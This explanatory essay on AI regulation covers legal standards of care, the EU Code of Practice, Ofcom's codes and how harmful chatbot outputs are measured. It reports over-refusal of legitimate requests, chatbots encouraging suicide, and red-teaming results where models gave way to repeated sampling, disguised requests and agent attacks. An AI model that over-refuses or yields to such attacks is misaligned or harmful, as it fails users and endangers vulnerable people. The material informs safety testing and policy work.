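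How much withdrawal matters depends on the product. Children who lost access to a vaccine could die of whooping cough, while a 15-year-old who loses an AI boyfriend loses something much less important. If nobody can make one that is safe for her, withdrawal may be the right result. Newsom's objection is stronger for a general chatbot that she also uses for homework. AB 1064 tried to exclude such products by defining a companion chatbot as one that remembers the user, asks unprompted emotional questions and sustains a personal dialogue. A company could therefore have stayed in the children's market by removing those features. But general-purpose chatbots increasingly remember their users too, so the definition excluded them less reliably than the bill's supporters hoped.

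Congress also kept vaccines on sale by creating a fund in 1986, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without proof of fault. A legislature could similarly impose strict liability on chatbot companies, making them pay for the harm their products cause however careful they were, while keeping the products legal to supply. A company would have a reason to stay in the market as long as its chatbot earned more than the harm cost, though payment after a death is a poor substitute for preventing it.

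### What reasonable care requires

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, concerned much larger harms, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to take "reasonable care" to put appropriate safeguards in place, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" instead. After criticism from AI companies, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced this in August 2024 with the standard that courts already used in negligence cases.

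Newsom's veto had little to do with the reasonable care standard. He objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models, regardless of whether anyone was using them in risky settings. So the bill's failure is not evidence that the standard is too strict or too vague for AI.

American courts have a well-known test for what is reasonable, which Judge Learned Hand set out in the 1947 appeal *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour in January 1944 and sunk, with nobody on board to notice that it was leaking. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits those precautions has failed to take care if B is less than P times L. A safeguard seldom removes a risk completely, so the useful comparison is between its burden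 and the expected loss it would avert.

Suppose again that a chatbot has a million conversations a year with at-risk users and encourages suicide in a hundred of them. If one in fifty of these failures contributes to a death, and a court values each death at $10 million, the expected loss is two deaths, or $20 million, a year.

The company could install a second model that reads the whole history of a conversation and intervenes when it detects danger. The second model would cost $3 million a year to run. It would also interrupt many people who are in no danger, such as a widower talking about his wife's funeral, and the harm to them is valued at another $1 million. If the second model halves the failures, it averts $10 million of expected loss for $4 million, so a company that doesn't install it has failed to take reasonable care.

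The company could then hire trained staff to take over the worst conversations, at a cost of $12 million a year. If they halved the remaining failures, they would prevent another $5 million of harm a year. Hand's formula would not require the company to hire them, although on these figures one more person would die every two years without them.

These answers depend on how often a failure contributes to a death, which nobody knows. If the rate is one in 500 instead of one in 50, the second model averts only $1 million in harm, and its $4 million cost is no longer justified. For the catastrophes in SB 1047, estimates of P could differ by a factor of a thousand. Juries don't usually do this arithmetic. The formula is more useful for showing what the two sides should argue about and for making a company that rejects a safeguard explain why.

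British safety law starts from the same comparison but gives more weight to safety. Many of its duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase that the Court of Appeal interpreted in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, after the side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The court held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may omit a precaution only if it can prove that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

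"Grossly" has no fixed value. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, mentions a factor of about 3 for risks to workers and up to 10 for high risks to the public. With a factor of 3, the chatbot company would have to hire the staff, because $12 million is only 2.4 times the $5 million they would save. The European Commission argued that even this test was too lenient, since an EU directive obliges employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect of their work, but the EU's Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007.

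The British version seems the better model for guardrails. The provider knows what a safeguard would cost and has the logs that show how often the chatbot fails, so it makes sense for the provider to carry the burden of proof. The figures will usually be doubtful, and the doubt then counts in favour of the safeguard. But a company may add guardrails that do more harm than good, because complaints about a dangerous answer are easier to count than the distress of people the chatbot refused to talk to. A regulator using this test would have to include over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, among the sacrifices.

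American product liability law avoids much of the arithmetic by comparing the product with another. Under an influential 1998 restatement of the law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Many states require the injured person to identify such an alternative. Clement-Jones told the Lords that the families of Setzer and of Adam Raine, another American teenager who died by suicide, both sued on the basis that a chatbot can be a defective product.

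This test is easier to apply to a chatbot than to a car. An expert can't repeat a fatal crash with different brakes and the same driver, but can feed the girl's side of the conversation to the chatbot a thousand times with a proposed safeguard and a thousand times without it. The alternative might be a competitor's filter or an earlier version of the same model that behaved better. The experiment is imperfect because the girl would have written something else if the chatbot had answered differently in the second week. The alternative also has to be a decent product. A chatbot that refuses to discuss food would not have encouraged her to skip meals, but it also couldn't help users plan dinner.

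The 1998 restatement allows a court to find a product defective even without a safer alternative design, if the product is very dangerous and has very little value. Its examples include an exploding cigar. An app that makes fake nude images of classmates would be a good candidate.

### Proportionate measures

The Online Safety Act requires services to use "proportionate measures" to prevent people from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content. What is proportionate depends especially on the findings of the service's own risk assessment and on the provider's size and capacity. Because size and capacity count, this standard is looser for a small company than Hand's formula or the *Edwards* test, neither of which excuses a company from taking a precaution because it is poor. Under the Act, a three-person company might not have to buy the second model, even though it would save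 ten times its cost.

The people who designed the Act still defend this approach. Sir Jeremy Wright, the former minister responsible for the plans that preceded it, told a House of Lords inquiry in November 2026 that a list of dos and don'ts goes out of date almost as soon as it is written (Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026)). But he also thought the Act allowed Ofcom to do more than it was willing to do. According to the committee's chair, Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Act's child-protection duties took effect. Wright suggested that new harms might be multiplying as fast as services dealt with old ones, which is possible but hard to check.

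The witnesses' evidence also showed that people read the Act differently. Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft bill, said the Act "did not require perfection" but did expect companies to look for illegal content before anybody complained. By his account, Ofcom has told the committee that the Act contains no such obligation. He contrasted the Act with a Canadian bill that expressly rules one out. If it is still unclear after three years whether a duty to "prevent" includes this obligation, a provider can learn little from the word "proportionate".

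Woods, another witness, noticed that Ofcom's codes concentrate on the two measures the Act mentions, takedown systems and age checks. She had expected the regulator to go further without explicit instructions. This matters for chatbots because the new power lets ministers simply copy the Act's existing duties. A takedown system does little for a girl alone with a chatbot, since nobody else sees what it writes. If ministers want providers to test long conversations, they would be wise to say so in the regulations.

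### Frameworks that companies write themselves

The loosest kind of duty leaves the level of safety to the company. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must cover subjects such as risk thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators, but the law doesn't set a maximum level of risk. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

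New York nearly went further. The RAISE Act, as the state's legislature first passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. California's SB 1047 had contained a similar prohibition. Both would have set a minimum level of safety for frontier models, but neither prohibition became law.

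The obvious objection is that companies can choose promises that are easy to keep. A developer that promises to simulate 5,000 ten-week conversations before each release breaks the law if it skips one, but it could hardly break a promise to "assess risks as appropriate." Its lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer the vaguer promise. The penalty is also small, since SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company it covers.

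Publishing a framework puts some pressure on companies. Journalists, customers and competitors can compare the frameworks, employees can point to a broken promise, and SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A framework may also help an injured person in court, because a developer that called a safeguard necessary and then left it out will struggle to argue that the safeguard was unreasonable. That legal risk gives developers another reason to write less in their frameworks.

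The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can discover that a developer has ignored its framework, but a clean audit is weak evidence of safety if the framework commits the developer to little.

A single sentence in the statute banning unreasonable risk, like the one New York removed, could fill this gap. Developers would then use their frameworks to explain how they meet a standard set by someone else, as they already do under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and a regulator could reject a framework for being too weak. Without that sentence, the regulator can only check whether a company does what it promised.

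None of this would help the girl with the companion chatbot. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Harm to a thousand teenagers in a thousand separate chatbot conversations would probably not meet that definition.

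## Who fills in the detail when the statute stays general?

Lawmakers usually leave the detail to a regulator, a standards body or a panel of experts. The statute states a goal, such as reducing a risk. A second document, often called a standard or a code of practice, lists measures for reaching the goal, and a company that follows them gets some legal protection. A company may use another method but has to show that the method meets the goal. When the technology changes, officials revise the second document rather than the statute.

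How much legal protection a company gets from following a code or recommended measures varies widely. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a service that takes the recommended measures has complied with its duty. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that follows the code for general-purpose models gets more trust from the regulator and perhaps a smaller fine.

### The model from product safety

The EU has used the "New Approach" for products since 1985. The law sets only "essential requirements", and standards bodies work out the technical details. Before 1985, governments tried to agree on those details for each product in the legislation itself, which could take many years.

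EU machinery law, for example, requires the manufacturer of a saw to protect people from its moving parts, but doesn't give the dimensions of a guard. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write a standard. Their committees, which include many engineers from industry, might specify a guard with a gap of at most 8 millimetres (an invented figure). If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes the standard a "harmonised standard".

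A manufacturer that builds the guard to this size gains a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that the saw meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Another manufacturer may instead sell a saw that stops the blade when it touches skin, but must itself demonstrate that this protects people.

The AI Act copies this arrangement for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes long delays in producing the standards. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. Lawmakers gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, which now apply in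 stages from December 2027 to August 2028.

The Commission announced the first harmonised AI standard, EN 18286:2026, on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a report by the Spanish engineering outlet Ingenieros.es. The standard covers quality management, meaning a company's procedures for designing, testing and documenting its systems. The other requested standards were still in development that month.

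For general-purpose models, the Commission had not even requested a standard. There may be good reasons to wait. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that most risk-management standards for AI predate today's general-purpose systems and that scientists have not reached a stable consensus on how to manage the risks of these systems. A standard written now could give legal protection to poor practice. The Commission instead points providers to a code of practice.

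### From Article 55 to a measure

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models. These providers must test their models, including by attacking them as a malicious user would, and "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The article doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough.

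The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands this article into ten commitments, each divided into measures. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, according to a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

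A provider that signs the Code writes a framework describing how it manages risk. For each model, it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the analysis. It may release the model only after judging the risks acceptable, and it must explain its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

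Every signatory must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In an invented example, a provider tests whether its model would help a novice make a biological weapon by giving novices a set of laboratory-planning problems. Some may use the model, while the others may use only a search engine. Under its framework, the provider treats the model as dangerous if the people using it solve at least twice as many problems as the others.

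The result is 1.6 times as many. The provider adds a safety margin of 0.2, because its testers may have underestimated what the model can do, which brings the figure to 1.8. This is below the threshold of 2, so the provider releases the model with its usual filters. Its framework also has to describe, in advance, the extra safeguards it would need if a model reached 2.

The provider chose the figure of 2 itself, because the Code doesn't set one. The Code requires that risk tiers be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, that at least one tier be higher than the model has reached, and that the provider justify them. A competitor could choose 3, compare its model with a textbook instead of a search engine, and release a more dangerous model under the same Code. The AI Office could reject the competitor's justification as inadequate, but it would have no official figure to cite.

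This is an obstacle for supervisors. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* concludes that providers' biological evaluations are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) contrasts the Code with American aviation rules, which allow fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It argues that regulators should eventually set explicit thresholds for AI, but acknowledges that AI risk management is too young to define them for every risk. China already has a standard that sets numerical thresholds for some harmful outputs.

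The Code also lets providers choose their guardrails. Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" safeguards that are sufficiently robust against jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how the provider distributes the model. Its examples include filtering training data, checking requests and outputs, training the model to refuse, and admitting only vetted users at first. As with the list in recital 12 of the nudification ban, a provider need not use any particular one.

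The Code is more demanding about quality, since many of its measures require methods that are at least "state of the art". METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reads this as a requirement to meet and exceed best practice. On that reading, the Code is stricter than the marking rule in Article 50(2), which refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. A provider couldn't defend an ordinary filter under the Code by saying that its competitors use the same one.

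### What signing is worth

Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not appear to give signatories a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament's researchers note that only harmonised standards provide this benefit, and Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), a law firm's guide, agrees. AI Frontiers and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) both state that signatories who follow the Code do gain the presumption. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but under the Code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

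Signatories still gain something. The Commission promises them "increased trust" and will consider their adherence when it sets fines, according to the law firm Skadden (2025). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the Commission will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code. A signatory therefore knows what officials will look at, though it can't be sure of satisfying them.

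A company that doesn't sign the Code must show in some other way that it complies. Meta, for example, declined to sign in July 2025. A non-signatory has to report its measures to the AI Office and may receive more requests for information. GovAI points out that the Code also influences how the Commission judges these alternatives. A company with an unusual method will probably have to explain, measure by measure, why its method works as well as the Code's.

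The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from these requests that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters "another way". The Code has therefore become the reference point even for companies that refused to sign it.

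### Following one commitment down to the evidence

Article 55 doesn't specify who inside a company should assess and mitigate the risks, but Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to define responsibilities, provide the necessary resources and promote a healthy risk culture.

Measure 8.1 divides the responsibilities into four jobs. A board committee oversees the company's risk management. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them but must not run research or products. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks whether these arrangements are adequate and tells the board. The division resembles a corporate governance model that *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) adapted for AI companies.

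The measure also has its own small safe harbour, under which a company that assigns the four jobs in this way, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. If the head of product also acts as the independent monitor, the company loses this presumption and has to defend its arrangement on other grounds.

Even this left companies with questions. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret the commitment. It focuses on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the measure's purpose, and looks at good practice in other safety-critical industries. It turns the results into a detailed checklist for a duty that the statute states in a few words.

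The first piece of evidence is the company's framework, which must describe how the company has allocated the responsibilities. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of the company confirming the framework. To check the description, officials could ask for board minutes, the monitor's job description, and the budget and computing power available to the monitor's team. The Code also suggests anonymous surveys to find out whether staff feel able to raise concerns.

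A general assurance would not be worth much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the chip maker NVIDIA half marks for risk ownership because its framework stated that roles were clearly defined but did not identify who owned which risk. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends using internal auditors to get better evidence, because they can keep examining the controls as the systems change.

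Commitment 8 should remain useful as the technology changes, because a company will need somebody independent to question its releases, whether its models are chatbots or something not yet invented. But a company could appoint excellent people to all four jobs and still have a weak filter.

### Ofcom's codes

British law gives much firmer protection. Section 49 of the Online Safety Act creates a true safe harbour, under which Ofcom must treat a service as complying with a safety duty if the service takes the measures a code recommends for that duty. A service may take other measures instead, but it must record them and explain how they meet the duty.

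The codes are more specific than the Act. For example, the first ones, in force since March 2025, recommend that certain services use hash matching, which compares each uploaded picture with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. This works well against copies but not against newly AI-generated pictures, because no fingerprints of them exist yet. A service that follows the whole code has complied even if such pictures get through.

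The remedy is to change the code. Ofcom's *Additional Safety Measures* (2025) began as a consultation in June 2025, and its proposals included wider use of automated detection. On 16 November 2026 Ofcom announced strengthened rules under which sites and apps must introduce "more robust measures" against child sexual abuse material (Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026)). Once new measures are in force, a service that takes only the old ones loses its safe harbour, even though the wording of the duty in the Act has not changed.

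| | EU harmonised standard | EU Code for general-purpose models | Ofcom's codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | CEN and CENELEC | Experts appointed by the Commission | Ofcom |
| Who checks it | The Commission | The AI Office and a board of member states | A minister and Parliament |
| What a company gains by following it | Authorities must presume compliance until they show otherwise | More trust, narrower supervision and possibly a lower fine | Ofcom must treat the company as complying |
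| What a company must do if it prefers another method | Demonstrate that the product meets the law's requirements | Report its measures to the AI Office and show that they are adequate | Record its measures and explain how they meet the duty |

### Objections to delegating the detail

A code can become the most that a service is legally required to do. Suppose a new filter would halve the number of abuse images on a service at trivial cost. If Ofcom's code doesn't recommend the filter, a service that follows the code has no legal reason to install it. The code may also set a low standard. Woods, for one, had expected Ofcom's codes to go further.

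The EU Code avoids this by offering no safe harbour and requiring the state of the art. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a minimum standard of practice. But a company can spend millions on following it and still be in breach. A presumption of conformity seems the best compromise for AI, because it protects a company until an authority produces evidence that the company's safeguards don't work. Ofcom's safe harbour suits measures whose effects people already understand well.

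Companies also help write the rules that bind them. They know the most about the technology, but involving them could let them steer the rules. More than 1,400 stakeholders of all kinds gave input to the EU Code. The most disputed example of possible company influence is the Code's treatment of fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts included violations of these rights among the main systemic risks, but the third draft moved them to a secondary category. Human rights groups objected. The final text still leaves these violations off the list of four risks that every signatory must examine, though signatories must consider whether their model creates other systemic risks, including risks to rights.

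The drafters argued that developers can't foresee every use of their models, so the companies that build applications on those models should answer for violations of rights. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits the developers. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* reports considerable tension over the issue and notes that covering rights more fully would have made providers' costs harder to calculate. Industry did not get everything it wanted. Lobbyists opposed giving outside evaluators broad access to models, but the final Code requires "adequate free access" for a sufficient number of them.

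When a statute relies on harmonised standards, a committee of engineers at a private association may fill in the detail. A standard for recruitment software, for example, may have to limit how much more often the software wrongly rejects women than men. That is a question about equality, but few charities can afford to send an expert to years of technical meetings. Outsiders also often have to pay to read the finished standard. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest required the Commission to disclose four toy safety standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request in November for more openness from the bodies that write the AI standards.

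The Commission can reject a standard, which is a partial safeguard, but it is more likely to notice a technical gap than a contestable judgement about fairness. It would be better for legislators to decide questions of fairness themselves. They did so in the nudification ban, where the article makes consent decisive and leaves others to decide only how to prove it.

Delay is harder to excuse, because a manufacturer can't use a standard that doesn't exist. The AI Act's high-risk rules have slipped by more than a year while companies wait. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" when the standards bodies fail, but it would then need the expertise it was relying on them to provide. The expert panel for general-purpose models worked much faster, finishing its Code in about nine months. The Code appeared in July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline but three weeks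 before the duties began. The heads of 46 companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, which the Commission refused. The panel's task was easier in one way, because a voluntary code with weak legal effects needs less agreement than a standard that protects everyone who follows it.

Finally, delegation can give ministers and officials wide powers. The original AI Act allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU (text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). The 2026 amendments removed this power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) quotes the reasoning that codes "have limited legal effect" and points out that, as a result, the most detailed rules bind only the companies that sign. The United Kingdom has instead widened ministers' powers, allowing them to extend the Online Safety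 Act to chatbots by regulation. Parliament can reject such regulations but very rarely does.

### Where the technology ends up

The layered method still writes technology into the law, but in a text that officials can amend more easily. Article 55 could have been written about almost any model, while the Code refers to fine-tuning attacks and to chains of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. If future models stop reasoning in words, several passages of the Code will be useless, but Article 55 will be unaffected.

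Revising a code is much faster than passing a new Act of Parliament, but it can still lag behind AI companies, which release new models every few months. Ofcom's strengthened measures took almost seventeen months from consultation to announcement. The chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases and continuous guidance in between. A code that gives examples, as Measure 5.1 does, at least lets a provider adopt a better filter without waiting for a revision.

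A flexible code can't correct a wrong assumption in the statute. Even if Ofcom revises its codes often, they can't cover a chatbot that falls outside the Online Safety Act. Lauro Fava, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, thinks that chatbots would probably need their own rules and that the Act is already too prescriptive.

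The AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risk and the Code requires them to make it acceptable, but each company decides what "acceptable" means. An open letter to EU leaders, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), objects that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Like the Illinois audits, verification couldn't fix a weak threshold. The Code is quite precise about which executive may monitor a release, but it lets the company propose how dangerous the released model may be. A public body would be better placed to set that limit, while the company could still choose its filters.

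## Can the prevention of harmful outputs be measured well enough to put a number in the law?

Regulators can measure harmful outputs well enough to put a pass mark in a technical standard, if the standard also specifies who tests the system, how many attempts they make and who judges the answers. A percentage in a statute would mean little without those details, because the same system can do well on one test and badly on another. China has gone further in setting numerical thresholds than the EU, the United Kingdom or the United States.

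### China's pass marks

In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document that required chatbots to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. A national standard that builds on it, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect in November 2025. CSET has translated both. The national standard sets three tests of what a model produces.

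| What the tester checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers clean |
| Whether the model refuses forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers permitted questions | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

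The question banks need updating at least once a month. The permitted questions cover sensitive subjects such as Chinese history, ethnicity and health. Without the 5% limit on refusing them, a chatbot could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

The figures are less binding than they look. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, and only the 90% appears in its main text, while the refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods. In practice, companies may face tougher requirements. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that most generative models in China needed the internet regulator's approval before release. According to the article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should decline. Roughly half of this second set concerned political ideology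 and criticism of the Communist Party.

The 31 risks include inciting people to subvert state power and harming the national image, as well as terrorism, pornography, discrimination and invasion of privacy. A high refusal rate therefore partly measures censorship. A democratic legislature could use the same method with a different list, but would have to change at least two things.

The 90% pass mark applies to the average over all the risks. Endangering someone's physical or mental health is one of them, and the bank needs only 20 questions about it. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a companion chatbot that gave a dangerous answer to all 20 would lose one percentage point and could still pass easily. A law meant to prevent a particular harm needs a separate pass mark for it.

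The 90% also applies to the model's direct output, before any further processing, so a filter that would have blocked the answer afterwards does not count. This definition favours refusal training and clean data over filters, even though the percentage looks technology-neutral. A legislature that wants to leave the means open should base the test on the finished product.

### What a pass proves

If a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of 500 forbidden questions to pass a test, it may answer at most 25. A chatbot with a true refusal rate of 94% is below the standard and answers 30 on average. But because results vary from sample to sample, it answers 25 or fewer about one time in five, and so passes. With the Chinese minimum of 300 questions, it passes more than one time in four. If its provider may retake the 500-question test with fresh questions, it has about a two-in-three chance of passing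 at least once in five attempts.

A good provider can also fail by chance. A chatbot that truly refuses 96% fails the 500-question test about one time in nine. A regulator that wants to be fairly sure of keeping out every chatbot below 95% could allow only 16 wrong answers instead of 25, but the 96% chatbot would then fail nearly four times in five. With 10,000 questions, both kinds of mistake almost disappear. A standard that sets a percentage without a sample size leaves open who bears the risk of a misleading test result.

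A 95% refusal rate is a very loose limit for serious harm, because a service that receives a million forbidden requests a year would still fulfil 50,000 of them.

Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If a chatbot passes 2,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.15%, because a chatbot with that rate has a 5% chance of passing all 2,000 (0.9985 to the power of 2,000). At that rate, a million requests a year would produce about 1,500 harmful outputs. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, *n* tests with no failures give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

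By the same rule, a provider needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that its chatbot encourages suicide in no more than one conversation in 10,000. Software can run that many short conversations in a few nights. But if the harm appears only after six weeks of use at 20 messages a day, the tester has to generate about 25 million messages.

The rule also assumes that the test questions resemble what people will ask, which is doubtful if the provider wrote them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses a related problem, which is that test sets contain hundreds or thousands of questions while services answer billions a day. It measures how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer, calculates how quickly that likelihood rises among the worst few questions, and extends the trend to a much larger number of questions. Engineers use a similar method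 to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river records. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test questions, so they seem better suited to warning a provider than to proving that it broke the law.

### Asking again

A tester usually asks each question once, while a user who gets a refusal can ask again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A user who tries 100 times therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, even though the system would refuse about 99% of the time in a test that asks each question once.

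A single failure rate doesn't show whether failures are independent. Another system might also fail 1% of the time, but because one harmful request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. Repeating a blocked request would never work on that system, though rewording it might.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested this on five small open-weight models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. The researchers sent each model 313 plainly harmful requests, 10,000 times each, without using any tricks to get around the refusals.

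| Model | Requests answered harmfully on a single try | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models that look equally safe after one try, using each model's most probable answer, are ten percentage points apart after 10,000 tries with the usual randomness. Innocent changes of wording could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a result for one wording does not reliably predict the result for another.

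The high figures need some caution because software decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, and each request was tried 10,000 times, about 63% of the requests would appear to have failed at least once, even with a perfect model. Some models scored far below 63%, so the software's error rate on their answers must have been lower, but an error rate too small to notice in an ordinary test can still distort the results over 10,000 tries. The models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones and ran without filters. Few people would type the same request 10,000 times, but a program could, and a popular service may receive the same request from 10,000 people.

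### What testers have measured

Published failure rates since 2025 range from near zero to near 100%. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It sent 10,000 machine-written attacks to a version of Claude, which failed 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters raised the refusal rate in a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week. Despite the low failure rate on automated attacks, four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge.

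In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a comparison of Chinese and American models. When its testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models. DeepSeek helped draft the Chinese standard. The two tests are consistent, since a model may refuse a forbidden question asked plainly but answer it in disguise. But a regulator with only the plain test's result would have badly misjudged the model. An American agency is not neutral when comparing American models with Chinese competitors, so it would be good to have the comparison repeated elsewhere.

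Skill and persistence also affected the results of a public competition that Andy Zou and colleagues described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their instructions. Only about 60,000 attempts, some 3%, succeeded, but nearly all the agents produced most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 tries.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has studied more than 30 leading systems for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, also measures safeguards by the hours needed to get around them. AISI's experts got past every system they tested, but according to the UK government, the time they needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase.

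Resistance to deliberate misuse may be better measured in time than as a percentage. American testing laboratories already rate safes this way. A safe rated "TL-30" has to keep out expert testers with a specified set of tools for 30 minutes of working time, but the rating is not a guarantee that the safe will never open. Chatbots are at a disadvantage compared with safes because attackers can share what they find.

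Reported rates of over-refusal also vary. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer version of its filters refused 0.05% of real traffic. That is a hundredth of the Chinese ceiling, but the figures aren't comparable because the Chinese test uses only sensitive questions, while most real traffic is about everyday subjects. A low average can also hide a high refusal rate on one subject. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board found models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI more than twice as likely to refuse requests to criticise governments that restrict political speech.

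### Who decides that an output is harmful

People can't read 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests, so testers let another model judge most of them. In a 2025 study that compared such judges' verdicts with existing labels, Francisco Eiras and colleagues found that changing only the style of an answer raised the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Judges can also be too severe. The researchers who created the 313 requests found in 2024 that many earlier evaluations had overstated the danger because they counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it was useless to a criminal.

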